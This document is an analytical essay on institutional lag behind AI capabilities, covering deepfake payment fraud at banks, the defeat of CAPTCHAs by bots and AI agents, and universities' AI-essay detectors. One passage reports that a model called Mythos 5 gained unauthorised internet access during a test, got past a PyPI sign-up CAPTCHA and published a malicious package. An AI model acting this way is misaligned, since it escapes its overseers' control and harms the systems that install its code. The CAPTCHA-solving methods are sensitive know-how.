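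A bank that read the Forbes report could have learned that staff can't reliably tell a clone from someone they know. It might reasonably have replied that such attacks were rare and difficult, since the cheap voice cloning that fooled Lloyds Bank's software arrived only in February 2023, but that argument is weaker for large payments than for account balances because fraudsters can afford to spend more on the attack. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a Europol report of criminals willing to pay $16,000 for custom deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people), which is less than a twentieth of one per cent of $35 million. Criminals who can hire an expert also don't need the skills themselves. For payments of this size, the capability was arguably available by October 2021, 52 months before the Fideuram fraud. Counting from February 2023 gives 36 months.

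The second case became public in February 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction. He was suspicious, but he sent the money after a video call in which fakes that looked and sounded like senior colleagues confirmed the request.

Il Post correctly gives the loss as about $25 million but wrongly describes the victim as a financial institution. Jagtiani and colleagues put the loss at $3.2 million. They cite a CNN report with "$25 million" in its headline and seem to have read that as Hong Kong dollars, since HK$25 million is about US$3.2 million.

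Fideuram had two years to learn from Arup's experience, which should have been the more useful one to a bank because the video call removed the employee's doubts. After February 2024, telling staff to "get them on video if you're unsure" was risky unless the staff set up the call themselves, using contact details they already had.

Italy had also received its own warning in 2025, when fraudsters imitated the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, supposedly to free hostages. Prosecutors later recovered almost all of it. A cloned voice had deceived an experienced businessman whom every Italian banker had heard of. Still, a bank could have assumed that its procedures were better, because Moratti was sending his own money and had no finance department to consult.

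### Official warnings and what banks did

New York's financial regulator and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, appear to have issued warnings about AI and deepfakes in October and November 2024. The dates and what the documents required of banks are unconfirmed, so this section does not measure any lag from these warnings.

The Philadelphia Federal Reserve published Jagtiani and colleagues' article in March 2026, a month after the Fideuram fraud. The article recommends that banks use AI to spot doubtful payments early and slow them down, so that a person has time to check them. It also proposes a 90-day plan for introducing such a system. These recommendations are not binding, and a note on the first page says the views are not necessarily the Federal Reserve's.

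The argument for delaying payments rests partly on the speed of the fraud. According to the article, older wire frauds typically took two to three days, while those using deepfakes often finish in under 90 minutes. The Fideuram case fits the older pattern, since the payments were spread over three days. A delay would have helped there only if somebody had used the time to make a phone call. Banco BPI raised the alarm about money it had already received, so holding the payments for two days would have delayed the alarm by two days too.

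The article also points to Britain. After banks there invested in ways to interrupt suspicious payments, the number of frauds in which victims send the money themselves fell by 20% in 2024, and total losses from them fell by 2%. The average loss per case therefore rose by roughly 22%, so the banks may have stopped smaller frauds more often than larger ones.

American banks had begun to adapt by then. In March and April 2025 the trade publication American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies. Its *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that a third had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes in response. Another 47% were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. This suggests that many American institutions had recognised the problem within about two years of cheap voice cloning becoming available,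 well before the fraud at Fideuram. The answers are anonymous, though, and "adjusting processes" could mean anything from a new payment rule to a minor addition to annual training.

### Selfies and liveness tests

Remote identity checks replace the employee's judgement with software. An applicant photographs an identity document, then takes a selfie or records a short video. The software compares the face with the picture on the document. A liveness test then checks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a mask or a screen. Some tests require the applicant to turn their head or blink. Others analyse the lighting and skin texture.

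Generated faces threaten both steps. A good fake resembles the person on the document, and the software that produces it can also make the face turn and blink. A fraudster can hold the fake up to a camera or feed it into the bank's software as if it were camera footage. A test for screen edges or flat paper may work well against the first method but poorly against the second.

There is much less evidence on how well these tests perform than there is for voice. In early 2025 the advisory firm Datos Insights surveyed 73 financial institutions, and 77% called deepfakes a moderate or high threat to their application processes, American Banker reports. But a bank may be worried even if its checks work, and the survey covered applications in general, not just selfies. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a March 2026 American Banker story headlined "$300 AI Tool Kits Let Criminals Bypass Bank Security",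 but the headline gives no success rate.

Establishing when selfie checks failed would require an independent test, run with tools that criminals can buy, that reports how many generated faces pass and how many genuine applicants the software rejects. Surveys and headlines are no substitute. It would be wrong to assume that generated faces followed generated voices, and February 2023 should not be used as the availability date for both.

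Banks do not rely on the selfie alone. Stearns Bank told American Banker that it combines biometric login with other factors and with signals such as a change of device. Jim Mortensen of Datos Insights recommended adding behavioural signs, such as how a customer types or swipes. As with voice recognition, the extra checks make it hard to tell how much the face itself contributes.

Weak checks on new customers also make payment fraud easier, because thieves need accounts to receive the money. A bank that accepts false applicants therefore helps thieves defraud others, though there is no sign that anyone used a generated face to open any of the accounts used against Fideuram.

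### Would a call-back rule have been enough?

A sceptic could say that none of these payment frauds has much to do with beliefs about AI. Il Post calls the sequence at Fideuram typical of "CEO fraud", in which criminals pose as an executive to get an employee to send money. The method was in use years before convincing voice clones were cheap. Williams recounts that in 2018 a US court sentenced a man to 43 months in prison for his part in a ring that posed as executives and asked employees for transfers, some of them for "secret" takeovers. il Giornale lists earlier losses of €5.5 million at the gambling company Sisal and €18 million at the engineering group Maire Tecnimont.

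The standard defence is a call-back rule. Before paying, an employee phones the person who supposedly made the request, on a number the company already holds. An employer can adopt this rule without knowing anything about AI, and it works even against a perfect clone because it relies on who answers the phone, not on how they sound. A call to the number Molesini already had for Messina would almost certainly have stopped the first payment at Fideuram, as would a call to the executive's usual number at Arup.

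Most of this seems right. It is even unclear how much the cloned voice contributed at Fideuram, since Williams describes the WhatsApp message to the head of finance as the decisive confirmation, and that message involved no voice. The case is therefore poor evidence that the bank lost €39.5 million solely through ignorance of AI.

But a call-back rule can fail when people think they have already checked. Someone who has just spoken to a lawyer he knows, or seen his colleagues on a screen, may regard a further call as a formality, and an awkward one when the chief executive has demanded secrecy. The Arup employee was suspicious and sought confirmation on a video call, which would have been quite good evidence a few years earlier. An employer that understood what AI could do would have told him that a video call didn't count as confirmation.

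Such an employer would also have had a stronger reason to make the rule compulsory for everyone, including the chairman. Companies had known about CEO fraud for years, and many of them evidently still allowed exceptions. An exception for a familiar voice was a modest risk when impostors had to imitate the voice themselves, but cheap voice cloning made it a large one. A company that had not noticed the change would have seen no need to remove the exception.

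## CAPTCHAs after machines could solve them

A CAPTCHA is a short test that checks whether a website's visitor is a person. Websites use them when someone wants to open an account, buy a ticket or post a comment, because a program can do these things thousands of times an hour. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In a CAPTCHA the judge is a computer, as Searles and Tsudik (2023) point out in *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*. The test therefore needs questions that one computer can mark but another can't answer.

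### An unsolved problem as a gate

Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed the CAPTCHA in 2003 as a test based on a problem that AI researchers had not yet solved. In early versions, a program chose random letters, distorted them and displayed them for the visitor to type. The program could check the answer because it had chosen the letters, but few programs could read the distorted letters.

The inventors also saw a benefit if somebody solved the problem, because a program that could pass the test could also do other useful work, such as reading blurred print. Either the test would keep programs out or AI would advance. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik call this a seeming "win-win situation" in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*. But it left websites relying on a check that was always likely to stop working, and nobody was responsible for telling them when it had.

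reCAPTCHA, the best-known CAPTCHA, probably helped machines learn to solve these tests sooner. Von Ahn and colleagues introduced it in 2007 to turn visitors' answers into labelled data for machine learning, and Google bought it in 2009. The answers visitors gave to prove they were human also helped train software to do the same task.

### From distorted text to invisible scoring

Researchers were already using machine learning against text CAPTCHAs in 2004. The decisive result came in 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google published a neural network for reading house numbers in Street View photographs. It could also read distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

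By then Google was well into replacing the text. It had started using Street View images in 2012, and in 2014 it launched reCAPTCHA v2, which asks the visitor to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot" while Google's software examines signs such as cookies, browsing history and mouse movements. If these look suspicious, the visitor gets a grid of pictures and has to click on every square that contains, say, a traffic light.

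Within two years, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis had defeated both steps. Their 2016 system passed the checkbox every time and solved 70.8% of the image challenges, in 19 seconds on average. Existing image-labelling services, including Google's own reverse image search, could do the recognition. In 2020 another team solved about 85% of the image grids.

Google's next version, reCAPTCHA v3, came out in 2018 and has no puzzle of its own. It gives the website a risk score based on the visitor's behavior, and the website decides what to do about a bad score. Some real people score badly because they have little browsing history, and websites often show them the v2 grid. In 2019, researchers reported an attack on the scoring that succeeded 97% of the time.

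### The ETH Zurich study

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, three computer scientists at ETH Zurich, carried out the most thorough attack on the image grids. They started with YOLO, a publicly available family of object-recognition models that can run on modest computers, and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled pictures covering 13 kinds of object. Most of the pictures came from a public collection.

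The bot got through every CAPTCHA, even though the model's first guess was right 82.4% of the time. The model recognised 84% of bridges, 89% of bicycles, 97% of buses and every fire hydrant, so it must have done worse on some others.

These figures are compatible because reCAPTCHA offers a new challenge after a failure. Plesner and colleagues counted a run as a success once Google let the bot through, however many grids that took. The bot could also skip grids showing an object the model couldn't recognize. They compare their 100% with 68% to 71% in earlier work. If the earlier figures are success rates on single challenges, as the 2016 one seems to be, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

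The number of grids per run is more informative. In the basic set-up the bot needed 19 on average. With human-like mouse movements it needed about 8, and with a real user's cookies and browsing history it needed 2.7. A human tester under the same conditions needed 3.5, a difference from the bot that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The comparison shows that Google's system failed to tell the two apart, but with only one human tester it can't establish that the bot was as good as people in general.

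The bot needed 2.7 grids with a browsing history and 8 without one, though it was equally good at recognising buses in both cases. Google's software treated it as more trustworthy when it had a history, which casts doubt on what the pictures were for. The reverse happened when all the attempts came from one internet address. The bot did well for 20 runs and then got stuck, and the researchers gave up after about 200 challenges. As with the banks' voice checks, much of the protection came from layers other than the test itself.

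### People against bots

By 2023, it was no longer clear that people could beat bots at these tests. Searles and Tsudik had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use and compared the results with the best published figures for bots.

| CAPTCHA | People: time | People: accuracy | Bots: time | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
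| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha image puzzle | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds | not available | 5.3 seconds | 96% |

The table gives only a rough comparison of bots and people, though the bots appear to win nearly everywhere. The people were tested in 2023, while the bot figures come from separate papers, some of them years old, whose authors had good reason to report their best results. The accuracy figures for people include some who gave up partway through the study. For distorted text, Searles and Tsudik had no answer key, so they measured how often people agreed with one another.

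The claim that bots outperform people at every kind of CAPTCHA did not hold for image grids in the group's next study, at least for people who are young and used to computers. Searles and colleagues put reCAPTCHA v2 on a real account service at the University of California, Irvine, for 13 months, and recorded more than 9,000 solutions by over 3,600 people who didn't know they were in a study. On image grids these users, mostly students, took 10.4 seconds and were right 93% of the time, which made them faster and more accurate than the 2020 bot. Even so, a test that admits 93% of people and 85% of bots is of little use.

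Searles and colleagues also estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009. They assumed 100 million CAPTCHAs a day throughout. Five years of distorted text at 9.8 seconds per CAPTCHA comes to 497 million hours, and nine years of v2 at 3.53 seconds comes to 322 million. The second average is low because they assumed that four visitors in five only had to tick the box.

The weakest assumption is the figure of 100 million, which comes from a 2010 Google page. The paper treats it in one place as the number of daily users and in another as the number of CAPTCHAs solved. Web use has grown enormously since 2010, and most people are slower than Irvine students, so the true total may well be higher. The paper values the time at $6.1 billion, using a US minimum wage of $7.50 an hour, but the federal minimum is $7.25, which gives $5.9 billion. These estimates are good enough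 for an order of magnitude, though the paper's authors expect an economist to find them amateurish.

### What general-purpose models could do by late 2026

The bots of 2016 to 2024 were specialised programs that somebody had to build. A browsing agent is a general-purpose AI model that follows plain-English instructions to operate a web browser, so using one takes much less skill.

In 2025 AI agents were still fairly poor at CAPTCHAs. The best one tested in *Open CaptchaWorld*, a collection of 20 kinds of puzzle, solved 40%, against 93.3% for people. Late that year, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported results for reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 failed mostly because it spent so long reasoning that the challenges timed out. Roundtable sells a competing way of detecting bots, so it has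 a reason to make reCAPTCHA look weak, but it published its instructions and the success rates it reported are not dramatic.

Scores rose in 2026, though how far varied by test. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, using clean test pages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70%, and the weakest model 9%. Four of the eight read every piece of distorted text correctly. Scores fell when the researchers cluttered the page, and fell further when the page also required plausible mouse movements.

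*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported lower figures in September. Three commercial models solved between 49% and 69% of its puzzles, while two human testers solved 94%. The researchers also trained a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on 12,000 of the puzzles. This raised its success rate from 11% to 70.5%, and further training raised it to nearly 72%. An unusual puzzle may therefore protect a site only until somebody collects enough examples to train a model on it.

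With five tries, the model's success rate rose from 70.5% to only 86%, because it tended to fail the same puzzles repeatedly. If the tries had been independent, at least one would have succeeded 99.8% of the time. Four of the 20 kinds of puzzle accounted for three-fifths of the gap between the model and people, so a website that used only those four would keep out many more bots than the average success rate suggests.

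In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model had gained unauthorised access to the internet during a cybersecurity test and tried to register with PyPI, a public index of Python software. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that the sign-up CAPTCHA stumped the model. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, compared this with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA game, and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe.

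According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), Mythos 5 learned to solve the picture puzzles but at first spent more than two minutes on each attempt, by which time the challenge had expired. Once it worked faster, it passed, opened an account and published a malicious package that 15 real systems later downloaded. Readers who saw only the headlines about a frustrated robot would have wrongly concluded that the check had held.

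None of the benchmarks included GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5, so they probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year. In late 2026, general-purpose models seemed able to pass most common CAPTCHAs much of the time, though more slowly than a specialised program and less reliably than a person.

### Google moved on and website owners stayed

For CAPTCHAs, the supplier and the user of the check need separate dates, because they behaved so differently.

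Google had essentially no delay in recognizing that machines could solve distorted text. Its own researchers published the decisive result in 2014, two years after it had begun to change its product. Google took longer with image grids, launching v3 two years after the 2016 attack. The launch is good evidence that Google no longer wanted to depend on picture puzzles, but it was not a statement that the grids had failed, and Google kept them available.

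In April 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger service. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes an "AI-resistant" challenge in which a suspicious visitor has to scan a QR code. The service can also let in AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf, so being a machine is no longer enough reason to keep a visitor out. Existing customers did not have to do anything, and their set-ups would "remain exactly as they are today", so a website could go on showing picture grids without ever deciding to.

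Other suppliers have also moved towards checks that run in the background without a puzzle. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five of these, including products from hCaptcha and Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA v3.

*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) says reCAPTCHA v2 was still widely deployed in September 2026 because website owners like a visible test that is easy to install. There is no good count of the websites that use its image grids. About 13 million websites used reCAPTCHA in 2023, and Google said in 2026 that its service protected over 14 million domains, but both totals combine different versions.

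Distorted-text CAPTCHAs are also still in use. One of the tests given to Mythos 5 showed five letters to type in, and it read them correctly. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites into 18 categories, six of which involve reading text, though the share of websites using them may not be a third.

| Check | AI could pass it | Google's response | Lag among website owners |
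|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 2014 | Replacement under way from 2012, complete in 2014 | Some still used it in 2026, about 12 years on |
| Image grids | 2016 in research, 2024 with public tools | Puzzle-free version in 2018, grids still on offer in 2026 | Many still used them in September 2026, at least 20 months on |

The 20-month lag starts at the end of 2024, the year Plesner and colleagues released their code and argued that anybody could now carry out the attack with public software. That date fits the definition of availability better than 2016, when the attack still took a research team. Late 2025, when plain instructions to a browsing agent were enough, might be a better starting point if running published code counts as a special skill. If the attack was already easy enough in 2016, the lag is nearly ten years.

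We can't say how much of this was recognition lag and how much was response lag. Millions of website owners haven't said what they believe, and many have probably not thought about their CAPTCHA since they installed it. They had little reason to, since it was their visitors who spent the 819 million hours.

### Does a CAPTCHA only need to raise costs?

A site owner could reasonably defend keeping a CAPTCHA that machines can solve. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic, in that the task should take a person little effort but be expensive to automate. On this view, a CAPTCHA can deter bots by raising their operators' costs, so showing that a machine can solve one proves very little about whether it works.

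Suppose an attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Each success then costs *c*/*p* on average, and the attack is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than that. A CAPTCHA that bots pass 70% of the time can still stop an attack if each attempt is expensive enough.

The defence is stronger than it first appears, because attackers never needed AI. CAPTCHA farms pay people to solve the tests in real time, for what Searles and Tsudik call "very meager compensation". Anybody could pay to get past a CAPTCHA long before 2016. A machine that solves CAPTCHAs therefore makes a difference only if it is cheaper than a farm.

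For years, general-purpose AI models were probably not cheaper than human labour for solving CAPTCHAs. The best-documented example is Halligan, a solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, it solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 kinds. Salman and Bicakci give its cost as $2.40 per 100 solutions, and another solver built on commercial models cost $3 to $13 per 100. A person who takes 18 seconds per image grid and gets 81% right produces 162 correct answers an hour, which would cost $3.89 at Halligan's price. A CAPTCHA-solving farm would be cheaper if its labour cost less than that per hour. At a dollar an hour, 100 correct answers would cost about 62 cents. A website owner who read about Halligan could therefore have made a sensible decision to leave their CAPTCHAs unchanged.

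Salman and Bicakci's specialised system, by contrast, runs entirely on the attacker's own computer. A fast detector classifies most of the pictures, and a slower open-weight model handles the uncertain cases. Even if the slower model had to process all nine pictures in a grid, at 0.225 seconds each, the grid would take about two seconds. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour for a graphics processor, 100 such grids would cost about 6 cents. If only one attempt in four succeeded, 100 successes would still cost less than 25 cents.

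Altering the pictures hinders automated solvers only briefly. Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which a website distorted its CAPTCHA images every month to fool a detector. The distortions could cut the detector's accuracy to zero, but a slower model could still read the pictures, and its answers served as new training data for the detector. The system recovered every time without human help.

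The effect of a lower price depends on how much a solved CAPTCHA is worth to the attacker. A ticket reseller who makes $20 on each purchase would pay the farm, so the CAPTCHA was never protecting the tickets. A spammer whose fake accounts are worth half a cent each would lose money at the farm's price of 62 cents per 100 but make money at 25 cents, so in cases like this cheap machine solving takes away protection that the website really had.

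Honest visitors also bear the cost. The Irvine students took 10.4 seconds over an image grid, time worth about 2 cents at the federal minimum wage. On the assumptions above, the machine gets past the same grid for about a quarter of a cent. The task was meant to cost software more than people, but it now costs people roughly eight times as much as software.

The cost argument works better for behavioural scoring. In the ETH Zurich study, a bot without a believable browsing history had to solve three times as many grids, and one that kept using the same internet address failed. Attackers have to buy histories and addresses, while honest visitors already have both. A site owner who wants to raise attackers' costs therefore has a much better reason to keep the scoring than the pictures.

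Google says its QR-code challenge should make automated fraud "economically unviable", but Zhen gives no test results. Software can easily read a QR code, so the protection has to come from whatever Google checks about the phone that scans it. If the challenge defeats machines, attackers can go back to hiring people, who have phones. Getting through would then cost roughly what the farms charge, so the challenge would protect sites about as well as CAPTCHAs did before machines could solve them.

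## Universities and AI-written essays

A take-home essay shows what a student knows only if the student wrote it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to get a competent essay in seconds, usually for free. Universities at first assumed that markers or software would spot these essays. Many later decided that no software could, and some still thought so in 2026, although the best detectors had become far more accurate by then. Universities therefore lagged behind both AI's ability to write essays and its ability to detect AI writing.

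### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its prose tends to contain few surprises. The detector runs the essay through a language model of its own and notes the probability *p* that this model gave to each of the *n* words the writer used. It then calculates the perplexity:

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*).

If every word had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", or how much the predictability of the words varies across the text. But people write predictable prose too, especially in a second language or in a rigid format such as a lab report.

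Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples. OpenAI built one by training a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by AI (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). Pangram and Originality.ai, two more commercial products, also use classifiers. Pangram's developers rely on "hard-negative mining", which generally means finding human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI writing and retraining it on them. A classifier can pick up differences that nobody could list, which makes it more accurate but leaves an accused student with no specific evidence to respond to.

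A watermark is a signal the AI company plants in the text. Suppose a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours one half. A person who doesn't have the key will use words from the favoured half about 50% of the time, or 200 times in 400 words, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 260 such words is six standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance about once in a billion texts. Watermarks can therefore have very few false positives, but they work only if the company adds them, and a student can reword the text or use a model without one. The commercial detectors that universities bought look for patterns of style instead.

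### What a 1% error rate does to honest students

As with a voiceprint, an AI detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software universities already used widely, sets a 98% confidence threshold for its AI detector. In its *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, the University of Melbourne explains that when the tool reports 40% AI text, it "is 98% confident that is the case". The share of accusations that are right also depends on how many students cheat, so no threshold can guarantee that it will be 98%, although a student could easily take the advice to mean that.

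Suppose 10,000 students hand in essays they wrote themselves, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing. Then 100 honest students face an accusation. If another 1,000 students hand in AI essays and the detector catches 90% of them, it flags 900 cheats and 100 honest students, so one flagged student in ten is innocent. If only 100 students cheat, it flags 90 of them and the same 100 honest students, and more than half of those flagged are innocent. In general, if AI wrote a share *π* of the essays, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the innocent share of flagged students is

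(1 − *π*)*f* / ((1 − *π*)*f* + *πs*).

The risk of a false flag also grows over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a plain style that triggers the detector once may well trigger it again. Fewer students would then get false flags, but some would get several, and a university could mistake the repeated flags for independent evidence.

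### From ChatGPT to the first switch-off

OpenAI released a classifier for detecting AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. At that rate, 10,000 honest essays would lead to 900 false accusations. OpenAI told people not to use the classifier as their main basis for a decision, and wrote that it was "impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text". It withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

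Turnitin launched its own detector in April 2023 with much bolder claims, saying it caught 97% of text from ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The company also warned instructors that the tool would make mistakes, as the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* acknowledges. After the launch, it conceded that results in real use differed from those in its lab, and that false positives were more common when the tool found less than 20% AI writing in a document. Universities had meanwhile adopted the tool quickly. Turnitin said it had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

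Vanderbilt University in Tennessee gave staff access to Turnitin's AI detector on 4 April 2023, after Turnitin gave it less than a day's notice and no option to refuse. It switched the detector off on 16 August. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023), Vanderbilt explained that it had sent Turnitin 75,000 papers in 2022, so an error rate of 1% could have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged. Turnitin had also not explained how the tool identified AI writing. Vanderbilt predicted that detection would "only become harder" as AI improved.

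Its other objection was that detectors were more likely to flag people writing in a second language, as Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in July 2023 in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. This bias made the 1% figure look worse, because an average can hide a much higher rate for one group. A university with many international students had good reason to stop using a detector until someone showed that it was no longer biased.

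### The Reading experiment

Markers were no better at spotting AI text. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested this at the University of Reading in England in the summer of 2023 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). With senior managers' approval, they created accounts for 33 fake students and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for five take-home psychology exams. The markers didn't know about the experiment, and 1,134 real scripts went through the same process.

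The researchers did little to disguise the AI's writing. They gave GPT-4 the exam questions with a standard instruction to cite academic literature, then submitted its answers almost unchanged. Some exams asked for four short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay.

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts for misconduct or poor practice, so 94% went unflagged. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI, and they flagged none of the 17 essays. With so few scripts, the true unflagged share could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 98%, but even 85% would be bad for the university. The published results give no matching figure for real students, so they don't show whether markers were more suspicious of AI scripts than of real students' scripts.

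The AI scripts also earned higher grades, by just over half a degree classification on average. Only 16% of the real scripts beat the median AI script in the same exam. The AI did worse than most students only in the final-year exam, and that result rests on three scripts. Some real students had probably used AI as well, which makes the comparison of grades less reliable.

The markers failed even though virtually all of them knew about the threat from AI and the department had told them to look for answers that seemed too good, covered material outside the course or cited irrelevant references. Vanderbilt gave its staff similar advice that summer and suggested comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. Reading's markers couldn't make that comparison because the marking was anonymous. The exam system didn't include an AI detector, so the experiment didn't test how well software would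 have done.

### Accusations and switch-offs in Australia

The Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by Australia's public broadcaster. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) describes a nursing student whom the university took six months to clear. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes kept her from getting a graduate job. Staff asked other students to prove their innocence with their notes and internet search histories.

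ACU disputes part of this. Its deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said that the university dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The documents Bergin saw suggest that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be true if the university opened cases based on the report alone and dropped them later, but by then the student had spent months under suspicion. ACU says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, but it won't say how many students it wrongly accused.

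ACU had known about problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it in March 2025. Mark Bassett, who is in charge of academic integrity and AI at Charles Sturt University, offered ABC an explanation of why universities were slow. He said that when the regulator asks what they are doing about AI, they can reply, "Well, we've got the detector".

That regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), was by then recommending changes to assessment instead. It had commissioned a first paper, *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), and in July 2024 all Australian higher education providers submitted plans for dealing with AI. In September 2025 it published further advice by Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*. They considered it "all but impossible" to detect AI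 use with certainty, and recommended redesigning assessment rather than investing mainly in detection. A university can allow AI, set tasks where its use doesn't matter, or supervise the student. They also warned that allowing any AI use in an unsupervised task usually means allowing it for the whole task.

In their non-binding advice, Lodge and colleagues describe two main designs for the supervised option. A university can put at least one secure task in every subject, such as an oral presentation, an in-class test or a practical demonstration, and require students to pass it to pass the subject. Or it can place secure tasks only at key points across a whole degree. The subject-by-subject design is quicker to introduce, but it means securing dozens of separate tasks and may push universities towards exams that test complex skills poorly. The degree-wide design needs fewer secure tasks but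 much more coordination, and it suits a nursing degree better than one in which students choose most of their subjects.

Curtin University in Perth had announced by early September 2025 that it would switch off Turnitin's AI detector on 1 January 2026. Its notice to students, *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), gave "trust and clarity" as reasons. A guide for Curtin staff said that they could not reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work. The University of New England went further in February 2026, dividing assessment into learning tasks, where students may use AI freely, and assurance tasks, which take place in controlled settings. It switched off the detector because neither kind of task needed one.

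Supervision, like the call-back rule for payments, works however good the AI becomes. Merely telling students not to use AI doesn't have this advantage. In June 2025, Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* reported on Australian research into "traffic light" systems, which mark each task red, amber or green for AI use. The researchers called such rules "essentially unenforceable" and said they could disadvantage the students who obeyed them.

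### How long four universities took

The table measures time from November 2022, when ChatGPT made AI-written essays available to everyone. The check is the university's claim that it can spot such essays, and a university counts as withdrawing that claim when it switches off Turnitin's detector.

| University | Acknowledged the problem | Detector off | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
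| Vanderbilt | August 2023 | August 2023 | 9 months | None |
| Australian Catholic University | By March 2024, internally | March 2025 | At most 16 months | At least 12 months |
| University of Waterloo | By September 2025 | September 2025 | About 34 months | None known |
| Curtin | By September 2025 | January 2026 | About 34 months | About 4 months |

These dates involve some judgement. The Reading experiment used GPT-4, and markers may have found the first version of ChatGPT easier to spot, so the lags could instead be counted from the summer of 2023. That would shorten every recognition lag by about seven months. ACU's date comes from internal documents, and if only a formal decision counts, all 28 of its months are recognition lag. Curtin's announcement did not mention accuracy, so its acknowledgement may date from a few months later, when the staff guide appeared.

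Baylor University, another early example, let Turnitin's AI detector lapse at the end of December 2023 because of doubts about its accuracy (*Turnitin AI Expiration*). That puts the university's exposure at about 13 months. Both universities acted on arithmetic and public reports that were available to everyone.

None of these dates marks the end of the take-home essay as proof of learning. A university that switched off its AI detector but kept grading unsupervised essays could still receive AI-written work. UNE is the clearest case of a university that stopped using the essay as proof of learning, which it did 39 months after ChatGPT's release.

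Many universities still use detectors. The University of Melbourne defends Turnitin's tool in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, reporting a false-positive rate of 0.7% on 800,000 papers from before 2019. Some staff may doubt the tool. One Melbourne student told the student union, UMSU, that someone at a misconduct hearing had admitted knowing "how unreliable the detection technology is". The university dropped the allegation a week later.

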